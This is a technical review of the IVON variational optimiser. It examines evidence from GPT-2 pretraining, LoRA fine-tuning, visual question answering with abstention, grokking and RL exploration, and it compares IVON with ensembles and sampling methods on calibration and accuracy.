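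The final scores on Fashion-MNIST and the shoes suggest that training broke down altogether. A network that assigns every image to the same class gets an average F1 of 0.018 with ten equally common classes and 0.167 with three. The reported scores match these values exactly and don't vary between runs at three decimal places. Overfitting or slightly excessive noise would be unlikely to produce the same score every time.

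IVON and VOGN discard each draw of noise once they have computed the gradient. The survey's method adds the noise to the weights themselves, where it remains until training corrects it. It also uses the same noise scale for every weight, so it can't reduce the noise on weights to which the loss has become sensitive. The survey therefore gives reason for caution about large, fixed perturbations late in training, but little evidence about a variance that training adjusts for each weight.

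Batch normalisation significantly improved performance on three datasets, all of them images, and harmed it on none, making it the best technique by that standard. Dropout improved performance on two numerical datasets but reduced F1 on CIFAR-10 from 0.740 to 0.477. A regulariser's value therefore depends on the network and data. Opperman and colleagues tested each technique alone, so their results can't show whether weight noise helps a network that already has batch normalisation or dropout.

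### The missing combinations

The CIFAR-10 results for noisy K-FAC come closer to answering that question. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* refines the method by estimating the variance more accurately along the directions that noisy K-FAC identifies. This improved accuracy by 1.55 points when the network had neither batch normalisation nor data augmentation, by 0.5 points or less when it had one of them, and by 0.2 points when it had both. A better estimate of the noise apparently matters less when other regularisers are present. That pattern is consistent with the gains from fixed noise in networks that lacked augmentation or weight decay, but it comes from one network and a comparison between two noisy methods.

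None of these experiments varies learned weight noise, normalisation and dropout independently. A suitable experiment would train the same network with no noise, fixed noise and learned noise, each with batch, layer and filter response normalisation, and each with and without dropout. Five runs of each of these 18 combinations would take about 34 hours, plus tuning time, at the 0.38 hours per run that Shen and colleagues report for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The networks without noise should use the same optimiser, so that the effect of its curvature scaling isn't mistaken for an effect of noise.

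Such an experiment could also distinguish between the explanations for IVON's trouble with batch normalisation. If the running statistics are the cause, recomputing them should restore accuracy without further training. If the cause is the randomness of the batch statistics, larger batches should help even when the running statistics are recomputed for both batch sizes. If the cause is the scale of the weights, filter response normalisation should fail at the same ratio of noise to weight length. Reporting the prediction from the mean weights separately from the prediction averaged over sampled weights would show which one each regulariser affects.

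## Experiments on language, visual question answering and reinforcement learning

Most language models are transformers, a network design that uses layer normalisation and so avoids IVON's trouble with batch normalisation. IVON's mean weights have usually performed slightly better than AdamW's weights, with the largest gains where training data are scarce. Averaging the predictions of sampled networks has mostly improved calibration, but in several experiments it lowered accuracy. Nearly all of this evidence comes from papers co-written by at least one of IVON's developers.

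### Pretraining GPT-2

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the NLL per token. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 from random weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each run processed about 49 billion tokens in 100,000 steps, going through the text several times.

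| Weights | Perplexity: AdamW | Perplexity: IVON | Fall in NLL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

The perplexities are rounded to one decimal, so the true gap for the smallest model could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. IVON improves the larger models more. Going from 355 to 773 million weights lowers AdamW's NLL by 0.109, and IVON's gain at 355 million weights is about a quarter of that. But Shen and colleagues report only one perplexity for each combination of model and optimiser, and IVON took about a fifth longer to train the two smaller models.

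The tuning also favoured IVON. Shen and colleagues chose IVON's settings by a grid search on a smaller model and gave each model size its own learning rate. For AdamW they used settings from earlier work and list a single learning rate for all three sizes. Such differences can matter more than the choice of optimiser. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared optimisers for language model pretraining and found that uneven tuning had inflated the reported advantages of many of them over AdamW. Neither that study nor *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested IVON, so it is unknown how much of its lead would remain with equal tuning. The GPT-2 results are good evidence that variational training works at this scale, which had not been shown before, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned AdamW.

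These results are even weaker evidence about flat minima. IVON's training loss was as low as AdamW's or lower. If the noise worked mainly by preventing overfitting, IVON should have had a higher training loss than AdamW and still done better on new text. The gain therefore looks more like faster optimisation than better generalisation, and a better learning rate for AdamW might produce the same gain.

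Averaging the predictions of sampled networks lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight samples. With fewer samples, averaging apparently does not make up for the damage the noise does to each network.

*SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) repeated the set-up with the 125-million-weight model and tested a way to make IVON's gradients less random. The method periodically computes a gradient on a batch 10 or 20 times the usual size and uses it to correct the following steps. Perplexity fell sharply when the correction began, whether after 30,000, 50,000 or 70,000 steps, so the randomness of the gradients limits IVON's results on GPT-2. But the extra gradients took so much computation that training was no faster overall, and tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same computation.

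### Fine-tuning on GLUE

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a set of language tests such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They report only IVON's mean prediction.

DeBERTaV3, with 440 million weights, averaged 90.7 over the eight tasks with AdamW and 91.1 with IVON. Its developers had published AdamW scores that average 91.4, which Shen and colleagues could not reproduce. They had too little computing power to try all the recommended settings, so they fixed the batch size and warm-up length and left out dropout in the last layer. IVON's 0.4-point lead is smaller than the 0.7-point gap between their AdamW runs and the published scores, so better tuning of AdamW might remove it.

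On RoBERTa, which has 125 million weights, AdamW averaged 85.9 and IVON averaged 86.0. The whole difference comes from one task, recognising paraphrases, and AdamW is very slightly ahead on the average of the other seven. Some of the test sets are also small. One has 277 examples, so IVON's 0.7-point gain there with DeBERTaV3 amounts to two more correct answers.

The learned curvature can also be used to merge fine-tuned models. Shen and colleagues merged five RoBERTa models, each fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of a different set of reviews. The merging formula gives a model's change to a weight more influence when that model's loss is more sensitive to the weight. The merged model reached an average accuracy of 94.0% with IVON's curvature estimates and 93.9% with squared gradients, which require another pass through all the data after training. IVON's estimates are therefore as useful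 for merging as the usual ones, without that extra pass. The comparison did not include a merge that gave every model equal influence, so it does not show how much the curvature estimates helped.

### Small recurrent text classifiers

Shen and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, with 2 million weights. The tasks were to tell positive from negative film reviews (IMDB), sort news stories by topic (AG News) and recognise grammatical sentences (CoLA). IVON's averaged predictions used 64 samples:

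| Dataset | Measure | AdamW | SGD | IVON, mean | IVON, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Accuracy | 84.7% | 85.1% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| | NLL | 1.929 | 0.468 | 0.428 | 0.568 |
| | Brier score | 0.285 | 0.233 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| AG News | Accuracy | 90.7% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| | NLL | 0.985 | 0.386 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| CoLA | Accuracy | 64.4% | 67.7% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| | NLL | 0.666 | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
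| | Brier score | 0.658 | 0.448 | 0.432 | 0.432 |

On the film reviews, the mean weights scored 4.5 points higher than SGD, but averaging the sampled networks' predictions reduced this gain by 1.8 points and raised the NLL from 0.428 to 0.568. Averaging predictions cannot raise the NLL above the sampled networks' average NLL, so that average must have been at least 0.568. The learned noise was evidently too wide for this task. The Brier score nevertheless improved, so whether averaging helped depends on which of the two proper scoring rules is used. On the news stories, averaging changed almost nothing, which suggests that the sampled networks' predictions nearly always agreed.

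IVON's lead on CoLA is misleading, because the network had probably learned only how common the two classes are. Its accuracy was 68.54% in every run. If 68.54% of the sentences were grammatical, a model that ignored its input and always gave "grammatical" a probability of 0.6854 would have an NLL of 0.623 and a Brier score of 0.431, which almost exactly match IVON's. IVON still scored better than AdamW and SGD, which had overfitted.

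The networks could reach almost 100% accuracy on their training data. Shen and colleagues say that AdamW and especially SGD needed careful tuning to avoid overfitting here, and that IVON was easier to tune. The gains on the reviews and news stories fit the pattern from the image experiments, where noise helped most when little else prevented overfitting.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

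W = W₀ + BA

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes 16.8 million weights. LoRA trains only about 65,000 if B has eight columns and A has eight rows. IVON, applied to the adapters, learns noise only for these weights, so it adds little computation. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) measured 316 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes of one training step and less than 3 milliseconds for drawing the noise and updating the weights.

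They fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on six datasets of multiple-choice or true/false questions that require common sense. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* with the newer Llama-3.2, which has 3 billion weights. Everyone who wrote either paper also worked on IVON. The table gives averages over the six datasets, and averaged predictions use ten samples. SWA (stochastic weight averaging) averages the weights from late in training but doesn't fit a Gaussian around them, as SWAG does. BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to the matrix A only.

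| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | AdamW | 76.1% | 0.218 | 2.24 |
| | Laplace | 75.7% | 0.073 | 0.65 |
| | SWA | 77.2% | 0.131 | 0.73 |
| | SWAG | 77.2% | 0.081 | 0.60 |
| | IVON, mean | 78.9% | 0.172 | 1.60 |
| | IVON, averaged | 77.8% | 0.106 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| | Laplace | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| | BLoB, mean | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
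| | BLoB, averaged | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| | IVON, mean | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| | IVON, averaged | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

IVON's mean weights have the highest accuracy on both models, 2.8 and 1.3 points above AdamW. The gain is larger when there is less training data. On the small version of WinoGrande, one of the tasks, IVON's mean weights gained 5.6 points on Llama-2 and 2.9 on Llama-3.2. On the medium version, they gained 3.1 and 0.2 points. This supports the suggestion by Cong and colleagues (2024) that IVON succeeds here because it prevents overfitting on small datasets.

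IVON is much better calibrated than AdamW, which is badly overconfident after fine-tuning, but it is not the best method for calibration. Laplace and SWAG have lower ECE and NLL on Llama-2, as do Laplace and BLoB on Llama-3.2. The 2024 paper describes IVON's averaged predictions as comparable to Laplace and SWAG on these measures. That is fair for the Brier score, which is 0.35 for IVON and Laplace and 0.33 for SWAG, but IVON's NLL is nearly twice SWAG's. On the medium version of WinoGrande, IVON's averaged prediction has a higher NLL than AdamW, at 2.16 against 2.03. Neither paper compares IVON with temperature scaling.

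On Llama-2, averaging lowered ECE from 0.172 to 0.106 but also lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. On one dataset, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, which left IVON slightly less accurate than AdamW. Cong and colleagues suggest that ten samples may be too few. They also found that users can trade accuracy against NLL by multiplying the learned variances by a number between 0 and 1 at test time. As this number rises, accuracy gradually falls and NLL usually improves. This is the same adjustment as changing the temperature of a cold posterior, but applied after training.

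On Llama-3.2, averaging lowered the score by only 0.1 points. One likely reason is a pruning step that the 2025 paper by Cong and colleagues adds after training. It sets the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances to zero and excludes them from sampling, so the widest noise no longer disturbs the sampled networks. This step also makes the comparison with AdamW harder to interpret. The results for the mean weights include the pruning, so some of the gain in accuracy and calibration may come from deleting weights rather than from training with noise.

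The benefit is less consistent on tasks where the model writes out its answer. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, another model with 3 billion weights, on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and took a majority vote over 32 answers. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights and 68.7% when the answers came from different sampled networks. On a set of Python programming tasks, AdamW did better on two of the four measures and IVON on the other two, all by small margins.

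### Visual questions with the option to abstain

A system that answers questions about photographs should decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Wieczorek and colleagues, who include Khan, one of IVON's developers, tested whether weight noise helps a model decide when to decline. They fine-tuned three models that process images and text together (ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3). One dataset, VQAv2, contains questions such as whether a traffic light is signalling pedestrians to walk. The other, NLVR2, contains statements about images that the model must judge true or false.

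Their main measure is coverage at 1% risk, which is the largest share of questions the model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping its error rate at or below 1%. A well-calibrated model can still have poor coverage. For example, a model that is equally confident in every answer can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The results below are for the larger BEiT-3, averaged over three runs. MC dropout and IVON's averaged prediction each used 64 passes.

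| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | AdamW | 78.6% | 0.039 | 32.2% |
| | MC dropout | 78.4% | 0.018 | 34.5% |
| | IVON, mean | 79.0% | 0.035 | 35.4% |
| | IVON, averaged | 78.9% | 0.018 | 37.1% |
| | Ensemble of three, AdamW | 79.5% | 0.020 | 37.0% |
| NLVR2 | AdamW | 88.3% | 0.041 | 41.1% |
| | MC dropout | 88.1% | 0.017 | 44.7% |
| | IVON, mean | 88.8% | 0.062 | 31.1% |
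| | IVON, averaged | 89.3% | 0.029 | 49.2% |

Accuracy hardly differs between the methods, but with averaged predictions, IVON can answer 5 to 8 percentage points more of the questions than AdamW at the same error rate. On VQAv2, IVON's mean weights alone provide more than half of this gain, with a single pass per question. On NLVR2, the mean weights do much worse than AdamW on both coverage and ECE, and IVON beats AdamW only with averaging. Training with noise therefore does not reliably improve a model's confidence estimates unless the noise is also used at test time.

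This is some of the best evidence that averaging over learned noise provides something temperature scaling cannot. Wieczorek and colleagues found that temperature scaling had only a small effect on coverage, whichever optimiser they used. Temperature scaling rescales a model's confidence but barely changes which answers it is most confident about. Sampled networks can disagree about one question and agree about another, even when the mean network is equally confident about both.

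Part of IVON's lead comes from a new way of measuring confidence. Wieczorek and colleagues take the average probability of the chosen answer across the sampled networks and subtract its standard deviation. An answer with probabilities of 0.90 ± 0.15 then ranks below one with 0.85 ± 0.02. On VQAv2, this raised the coverage of the larger BEiT-3 from 36.0% to 37.1%. With the average alone, IVON would still beat MC dropout but fall slightly behind the ensemble of three AdamW networks. The ensemble needs three times as much training but only three passes per question. On ViLT, IVON clearly beat the ensemble even with the average alone, with a coverage of 19.2% against 12.3%.

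Wieczorek and colleagues also mixed in deliberately harder questions from AdVQA. Accuracy fell equally fast with all methods as the share of these questions rose. IVON stayed better calibrated than AdamW, and its lead in coverage stayed about the same in percentage points.

For AdamW, they used the settings recommended by each model's developers, while for IVON they searched for a learning rate and a starting curvature h₀. They say IVON remains harder to tune, although the best learning rate and the best h₀ are closely related, so the search is effectively over one number. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) applies IVON to questions about sound recordings and notes that combining a small h₀ with a large λ can stabilise training. This fits the formula for the noise, in which a larger λ offsets a smaller h₀.

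### Delayed generalisation in in-context learning

Some networks fit their training data early but do badly on new data for a long time before suddenly improving, which researchers call grokking. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, studied whether a network's uncertainty can be used to detect when this happens. Theirs is the only study in this section by researchers who did not help develop IVON.

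They trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders. Each task has two hidden numbers, a and b, and the answer for inputs x and y is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. With a = 3 and b = 5, for example, the inputs 4 and 6 give 42, so the answer is 13. The network receives up to 32 solved examples and must infer the rule from them without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The hardest test combines unseen values of a and b with unseen inputs.

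Qchohi and Rossi compared IVON with networks trained by AdamW, to which they added a Laplace approximation for the last layer. They split the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into two parts, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the sampled predictions

If two sampled networks both give each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero, because their predictions are the same. If one network instead gives the first answer a probability of 1 and the other gives the second answer a probability of 1, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 for each answer, but all of its uncertainty is epistemic.

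With both methods, epistemic uncertainty fell sharply as the networks began to generalise, which happened when training covered 256 or more tasks. Measuring this uncertainty requires no correct answers, so a fall could reveal generalisation where no labelled test data exist. The fall also shows that IVON's sampled networks disagree more when the network has not learned the rule, as they should.

However, IVON did not generalise better. With 256 or 512 training tasks, both methods did well on unseen tasks with familiar inputs. When the inputs were also new, AdamW with Laplace succeeded over a wider range of conditions, and IVON was competitive only when training included the largest shares of the possible inputs. This counts against the claim that noise leads to better weights, but the comparison is far from even because the methods used very different weight decay. AdamW's was 1, while IVON's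 was 0.000001 or 0.00001 (the paper gives both values). At the peak learning rates, and with h at its starting value of 1, AdamW pulled the weights towards zero 30 to 300 times as strongly at each step. Weight decay can greatly affect when grokking happens, so this difference may explain IVON's weaker results.

Qchohi and Rossi also analysed a linear model in which the delay has a formula. If r is the number of weights divided by the number of training examples, and r is below 1, the peak in epistemic uncertainty on new data comes later than the peak on training data by about

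ln(1/(1 − √r)) / ((n/v)(1 − √r)² + 1/s²)

where n is the number of examples, v the variance of the measurement noise and s the prior standard deviation. With a very wide prior and the same n and v, raising r from 0.25 to 0.81 makes the delay about 80 times as long. The delay before accuracy reaches 95% follows the same formula, so the analysis links uncertainty to generalisation. It assumes a Gaussian that includes correlations between weights, however, so it does not describe IVON's independent noise exactly.

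### Weight noise as a source of exploration

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), gives each answer a score equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

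The answers therefore need to differ. The usual way to vary them is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely but never changes the order of the tokens by probability. Noise on the weights can change that order, so a noisy network may produce an approach that the original network would almost never produce. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) used IVON to supply this noise. Daheim and Gurevych also helped develop IVON.

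The experiments compared three versions. B3PO draws one noisy network per training step and uses it for all the answers. M3PO draws four and scores each network's answers as a separate group. C3PO also draws four, but puts their answers to each problem into one group of 16. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two models with 7 billion weights, Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math. The standard errors are about 0.5 points for Olmo 3 and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-Math.

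| Method | Olmo 3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with AdamW | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with AdamW, raised temperature | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| B3PO | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| M3PO | 43.2% | 46.4% |
| C3PO | 44.0% | 46.9% |

C3PO improved on GRPO by 1.1 and 1.5 points. When repeated on Olmo 3 with three random seeds, it scored higher each time, by 0.9 points on average. It also solved more programming problems, scoring 15.2 against GRPO's 13.8. B3PO, which changes the optimiser but uses only one noisy network at a time, did not improve on GRPO for Olmo 3. This suggests that C3PO's gain on that model comes from having different networks answer the same problem, not from the IVON optimiser.

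Training records support this explanation. Venkatkrishna and colleagues counted the problems on which a method found at least one correct answer while GRPO found none, then subtracted the number on which only GRPO found one. The difference stayed positive for C3PO and M3PO throughout training. Raising the temperature gave a negative difference and produced more answers that broke down into repetition. The improvement therefore comes from better training examples rather than from finding flat minima or averaging predictions.

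The noise must be the right size. With λ = 10⁹ and h₀ = 0.001, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.001. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues made λ ten times smaller, C3PO's accuracy on Olmo 3 fell to zero, and when they made it ten times larger, accuracy fell to 41.4%, below GRPO. The mathematics training set has only about 17,000 problems, so λ is nearly 60,000 times the number of examples. The noise is therefore tuned to add variety, and its distribution is far narrower than the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

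Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested whether IVON benefits from learning a separate noise level for each weight. When they gave every weight the same fixed noise of matching overall size, C3PO's accuracy on Olmo 3 fell from 44.0% to 42.1%, again below GRPO. This is rare direct evidence for learning the noise, but IVON had little time to learn it. With β₂ = 0.9999 and 559 training steps, about 95% of the starting value h₀ remains in the curvature estimate h at the end, so most weights should have had almost the same noise even when it was learned. In the preceding fine-tuning stage, fewer than 8% of the curvature values had moved more than 10% away from h₀, and starting from those values brought no benefit. Either a few sensitive weights matter a great deal, or the 1.9-point drop has another cause, such as variation between runs.

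The extra networks add almost no arithmetic, but current software runs them inefficiently. Each training step took 4.2 minutes with C3PO and 2.7 with GRPO. On the programming problems, C3PO reached GRPO's final score after 162 of the 270 steps, which at these speeds would take about 8% less time than GRPO's full run.

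## Comparative benchmarks against ensembles and sampling methods

Groups that did not develop IVON have mostly found that averaging independently trained networks improves predictions more than averaging noisy copies of one network. On small networks, sampling methods also did better than variational ones. However, Bayes by Backprop produced some of the most accurate text classifiers in a 2023 benchmark, and ensembles of IVON posteriors have come closest to a compute-intensive reference posterior.

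### Tabular foundation models

The most recent comparison, from October 2026, covers prior-data fitted networks, which make predictions from tables such as records of bank customers. These networks are transformers trained on a very large number of synthetic tables. Given a new table, they predict the missing labels in one pass from the labelled rows, called the context. This is known as in-context learning. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of one such network, TabICLv2, and tested them on 30 real classification datasets.

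They measured the relative gain in log predictive density, which is minus the NLL. A gain of 2.5% would, for example, lower an NLL of 0.400 to 0.390. The ensembles had eight networks, or four at the largest size, and IVON averaged 64 samples:

| Weights | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON, 1,000 rows | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | +3.10% | +2.48% | +2.65% | −0.24% |
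| 2 million | +2.89% | +0.65% | +2.56% | −0.04% |
| 7.5 million | +2.67% | +0.44% | +2.82% | −0.14% |
| 9 million | +1.69% | +0.18% | +1.81% | −0.06% |

The synthetic training tables had at most 1,024 rows, so a context of 10,000 rows is far outside that range. IVON's averaging helped only within the training range, and it helped less as the networks grew. Eight samples did about as well as 64, so drawing more would not close the gap with the ensembles.

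However, the two methods' gains are measured against different baselines. The ensemble is compared with its average member, and IVON with the network at its mean weights. Averaging can't do worse than the average member, but it can do worse than the mean-weight network, so only IVON's gains could have been negative.

On another 170 datasets, the measured benefit of averaging IVON samples depended on the baseline. With the smallest network, a single sample had an NLL of 0.4558, the average of 64 samples had 0.4489, and the network using the mean weights had 0.4464. Averaging was therefore 1.5% better than a single sample but 0.6% worse than the mean network. With the largest network, it was 0.7% better than a single sample and 0.2% better than the mean network. IVON looks better when compared with a single sample, as ensembles are, but the baseline that matters to a user is the mean network,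 because it is available without extra computation.

These figures measure only the effect of the averaging, not whether IVON's mean weights are better than those of an ordinary network. The training runs also differed too much to compare those weights. IVON trained for 200,000 to 300,000 steps, while the ensemble members trained for at most 18,000 to 42,000.

The choice of λ may also explain part of IVON's decline with size. Synthetic data are unlimited, so λ cannot simply be set to the number of training examples. Hülskamp and colleagues instead tuned it for each network, arriving at 1.92 million for the smallest and 19.2 million for the largest. At equal curvature, the largest network's noise is then only about a third as wide, so its samples vary less.

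They also tested two sampling methods, which take many small random steps through the space of weights and keep some of the networks they pass. Both started from the ensemble's members. One sampler, pSMILE, improved on the ensemble by 0.07% to 0.42%, and the other gave no reliable gain. Two of the researchers, Sommer and Rügamer, helped develop pSMILE, so bias against sampling probably doesn't explain its modest result.

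### Why independent runs add more than noise

Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. A large network has many separate regions of good solutions. Independent runs start from different random weights and tend to end up in different regions, whereas IVON's Gaussian is centred on a single set of weights, so its samples all lie close together.

The variational objective favours a Gaussian that fits one region of the posterior well over one that covers several. Suppose the exact posterior for one weight has two equal, narrow peaks at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian that matches only one peak has a divergence from the posterior of ln 2, or 0.69. A Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 reaches both peaks, but its divergence is about 78, because most of its samples fall where the posterior density is almost zero.

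Independently trained networks still disagree as network size and the amount of synthetic data increase. With 1,000 rows of context, pairs of TabICLv2 networks chose different classes for 7.5% of rows at the smallest size and 5.9% at the largest. More synthetic data reduced the disagreement quickly at first, but beyond about 10,000 tables it fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from a small share of rows, probably those with few similar examples in the synthetic data. Training hardly constrains predictions for such rows, so separate runs can produce different predictions.

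An ensemble is not always the best use of extra computation. Hülskamp and colleagues also trained eight networks at TabICLv2's full size of 27.5 million weights, each for about a quarter of the official number of steps. Training all eight took roughly three times as much computation as training the official network, and each prediction took eight times as much. On TabArena, which rates models by pairwise comparison as in chess, the ensemble scored 1552 and the official network 1575, a difference within the margin of error. The ensemble's practical advantage was that its members could train in parallel, finishing in about 37% of the official network's training time.

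### Realistic distribution shifts

The single-region explanation also helps account for some older results. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested Bayesian methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data as they might in real use. For example, the wildlife photographs in the test set come from cameras in locations not seen in training.

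Seligmann and colleagues compared variational methods, including Bayes by Backprop and an early version of IVON based on the 2020 paper by Lin, Schmidt and Khan, with other methods, including SWAG, MC dropout, the Laplace method and deep ensembles. They also built an ensemble from each method that normally describes one region of weight space.

| Dataset | Task | Result for variational methods |
|---|---|---|
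| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Early IVON clearly worse than the other methods |
| iWildCam | Identify 182 animal species | Accuracy close to ordinary training; early IVON better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop |
| FMoW | Identify 62 types of building and land use | Accuracy close to ordinary training; early IVON barely better calibrated |
| RxRx1 | Identify 1,139 genetic treatments from images of cells | Bayes by Backprop and early IVON clearly less accurate |
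| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Bayes by Backprop among the two most accurate methods |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Bayes by Backprop among the two most accurate, but more overconfident than ordinary training |

Variational learning had its strongest results on text. Bayes by Backprop and Rank-1 VI, a variational method that describes the weight distribution with fewer numbers, performed best. For these tasks, Bayes by Backprop learned noise only in the network's last layer. To check whether this restriction explained its success, Seligmann and colleagues applied SWAG and MC dropout to the last layer alone on the Amazon reviews, but both remained clearly less accurate. On CivilComments, reducing the ordinary network's weight decay raised its accuracy, though not to the level of Bayes by Backprop. Variational training therefore seems to have found better weights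 here without improving calibration, the opposite of what averaging usually does.

The early version of IVON was significantly less accurate than Bayes by Backprop on text. Seligmann and colleagues concluded that training with natural gradients was a disadvantage for this kind of transformer. The 2024 version later trained GPT-2 successfully, so the conclusion does not extend to transformers in general. The early version's uneven results on images may be partly due to batch normalisation, which the standard versions of these image networks use. Seligmann and colleagues left a seventh dataset out of the main comparison because batch normalisation, rather than the unfamiliar data, caused much of the loss of accuracy on it.

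On the image datasets, ensembles generalised better than any method that described one region, but they brought no such gain in accuracy on text. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text networks all ended in the same region because they started from the same pretrained weights. That fits the explanation above but can't fully account for the difference, because the image classifiers also started from shared pretrained weights, and their ensembles still helped after a similar number of updates (97,000 on iWildCam, against 84,000 on CivilComments).

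The benchmark used a signed version of ECE to separate overconfidence from underconfidence. This version subtracts confidence from accuracy without taking the absolute value, so a negative score means overconfidence. Ensembles almost always lowered confidence, which helped overconfident models but tended to make well-calibrated models underconfident.

### Closeness to a reference posterior

An ensemble of early IVON posteriors won the 2021 NeurIPS competition, which judged methods by how closely they matched a reference posterior. On CIFAR-10, this reference came from long HMC runs by Izmailov and colleagues.

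Agreement and total variation measure how close a method's predictions are to the reference's. Agreement is the share of inputs for which both predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over inputs. If the reference gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the method gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, both predict the first class, but the total variation for that input is 0.2.

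According to Seligmann and colleagues, every winning team used ensembles, and competition entries tend to be so highly tuned that they are weak evidence of a method's general quality. Their own test on CIFAR-10, with and without image corruptions, still supports the result. An ensemble of early IVON posteriors had the lowest total variation at every level of corruption, followed closely by an ensemble of SWAG posteriors. Even a single posterior from IVON, SWAG or MC dropout was closer to the reference than a deep ensemble of ordinary networks.

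That last result reverses the usual order, probably because the reference includes the uncertainty within each region, which a handful of ordinary networks leaves out. A method scores well on total variation by being as uncertain as the reference, whether or not that uncertainty is useful. For example, if the reference gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, a method that gives it 0.9 has a better NLL (0.11 against 0.51) but a total variation of at least 0.3. Izmailov and colleagues also found that their reference networks generalised surprisingly poorly to corrupted images, so matching them there is not necessarily an advantage. The competition is therefore good evidence that ensembles of IVON posteriors approximate Bayesian inference well, but only indirect evidence that their predictions are better.

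### Sampling on small networks

Sampling can follow the posterior's actual shape instead of fitting a Gaussian to it. Kobialka and colleagues compared it with variational learning on four UCI regression datasets, using networks with about 700 weights. The variational method learned a diagonal Gaussian with Adam, not IVON. The ensembles had ten networks, and the sampler, MILE, started from networks trained in the same way. The table gives the root mean squared error and the NLL, which can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed one:

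| Dataset | Error: variational | Ensemble | Sampling | NLL: variational | Ensemble | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.276 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Bikesharing | 0.318 | 0.253 | 0.262 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Concrete | 0.350 | 0.297 | 0.270 | 1.00 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Energy | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.95 | −1.56 | −1.95 |

Sampling had the best NLL on all four datasets and the lowest error on three. The variational method had the worst NLL and the highest error of the three methods on all four.

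Its NLL is probably misleading, though. It stays between 0.95 and 1.00 although the error varies almost threefold. A Gaussian prediction with a standard deviation of 1 has an NLL of 0.92 plus half the squared error, which gives 0.93 to 0.98 for these datasets, close to the reported values. The predictions therefore seem to have had a standard deviation of about 1 on all four datasets, eight times the typical error on the energy data. Excess weight noise could contribute to this, as the theory of diagonal Gaussians suggests, but a fixed setting for the measurement noise seems more likely because the values are so similar. The errors are a fairer comparison and show a smaller disadvantage.

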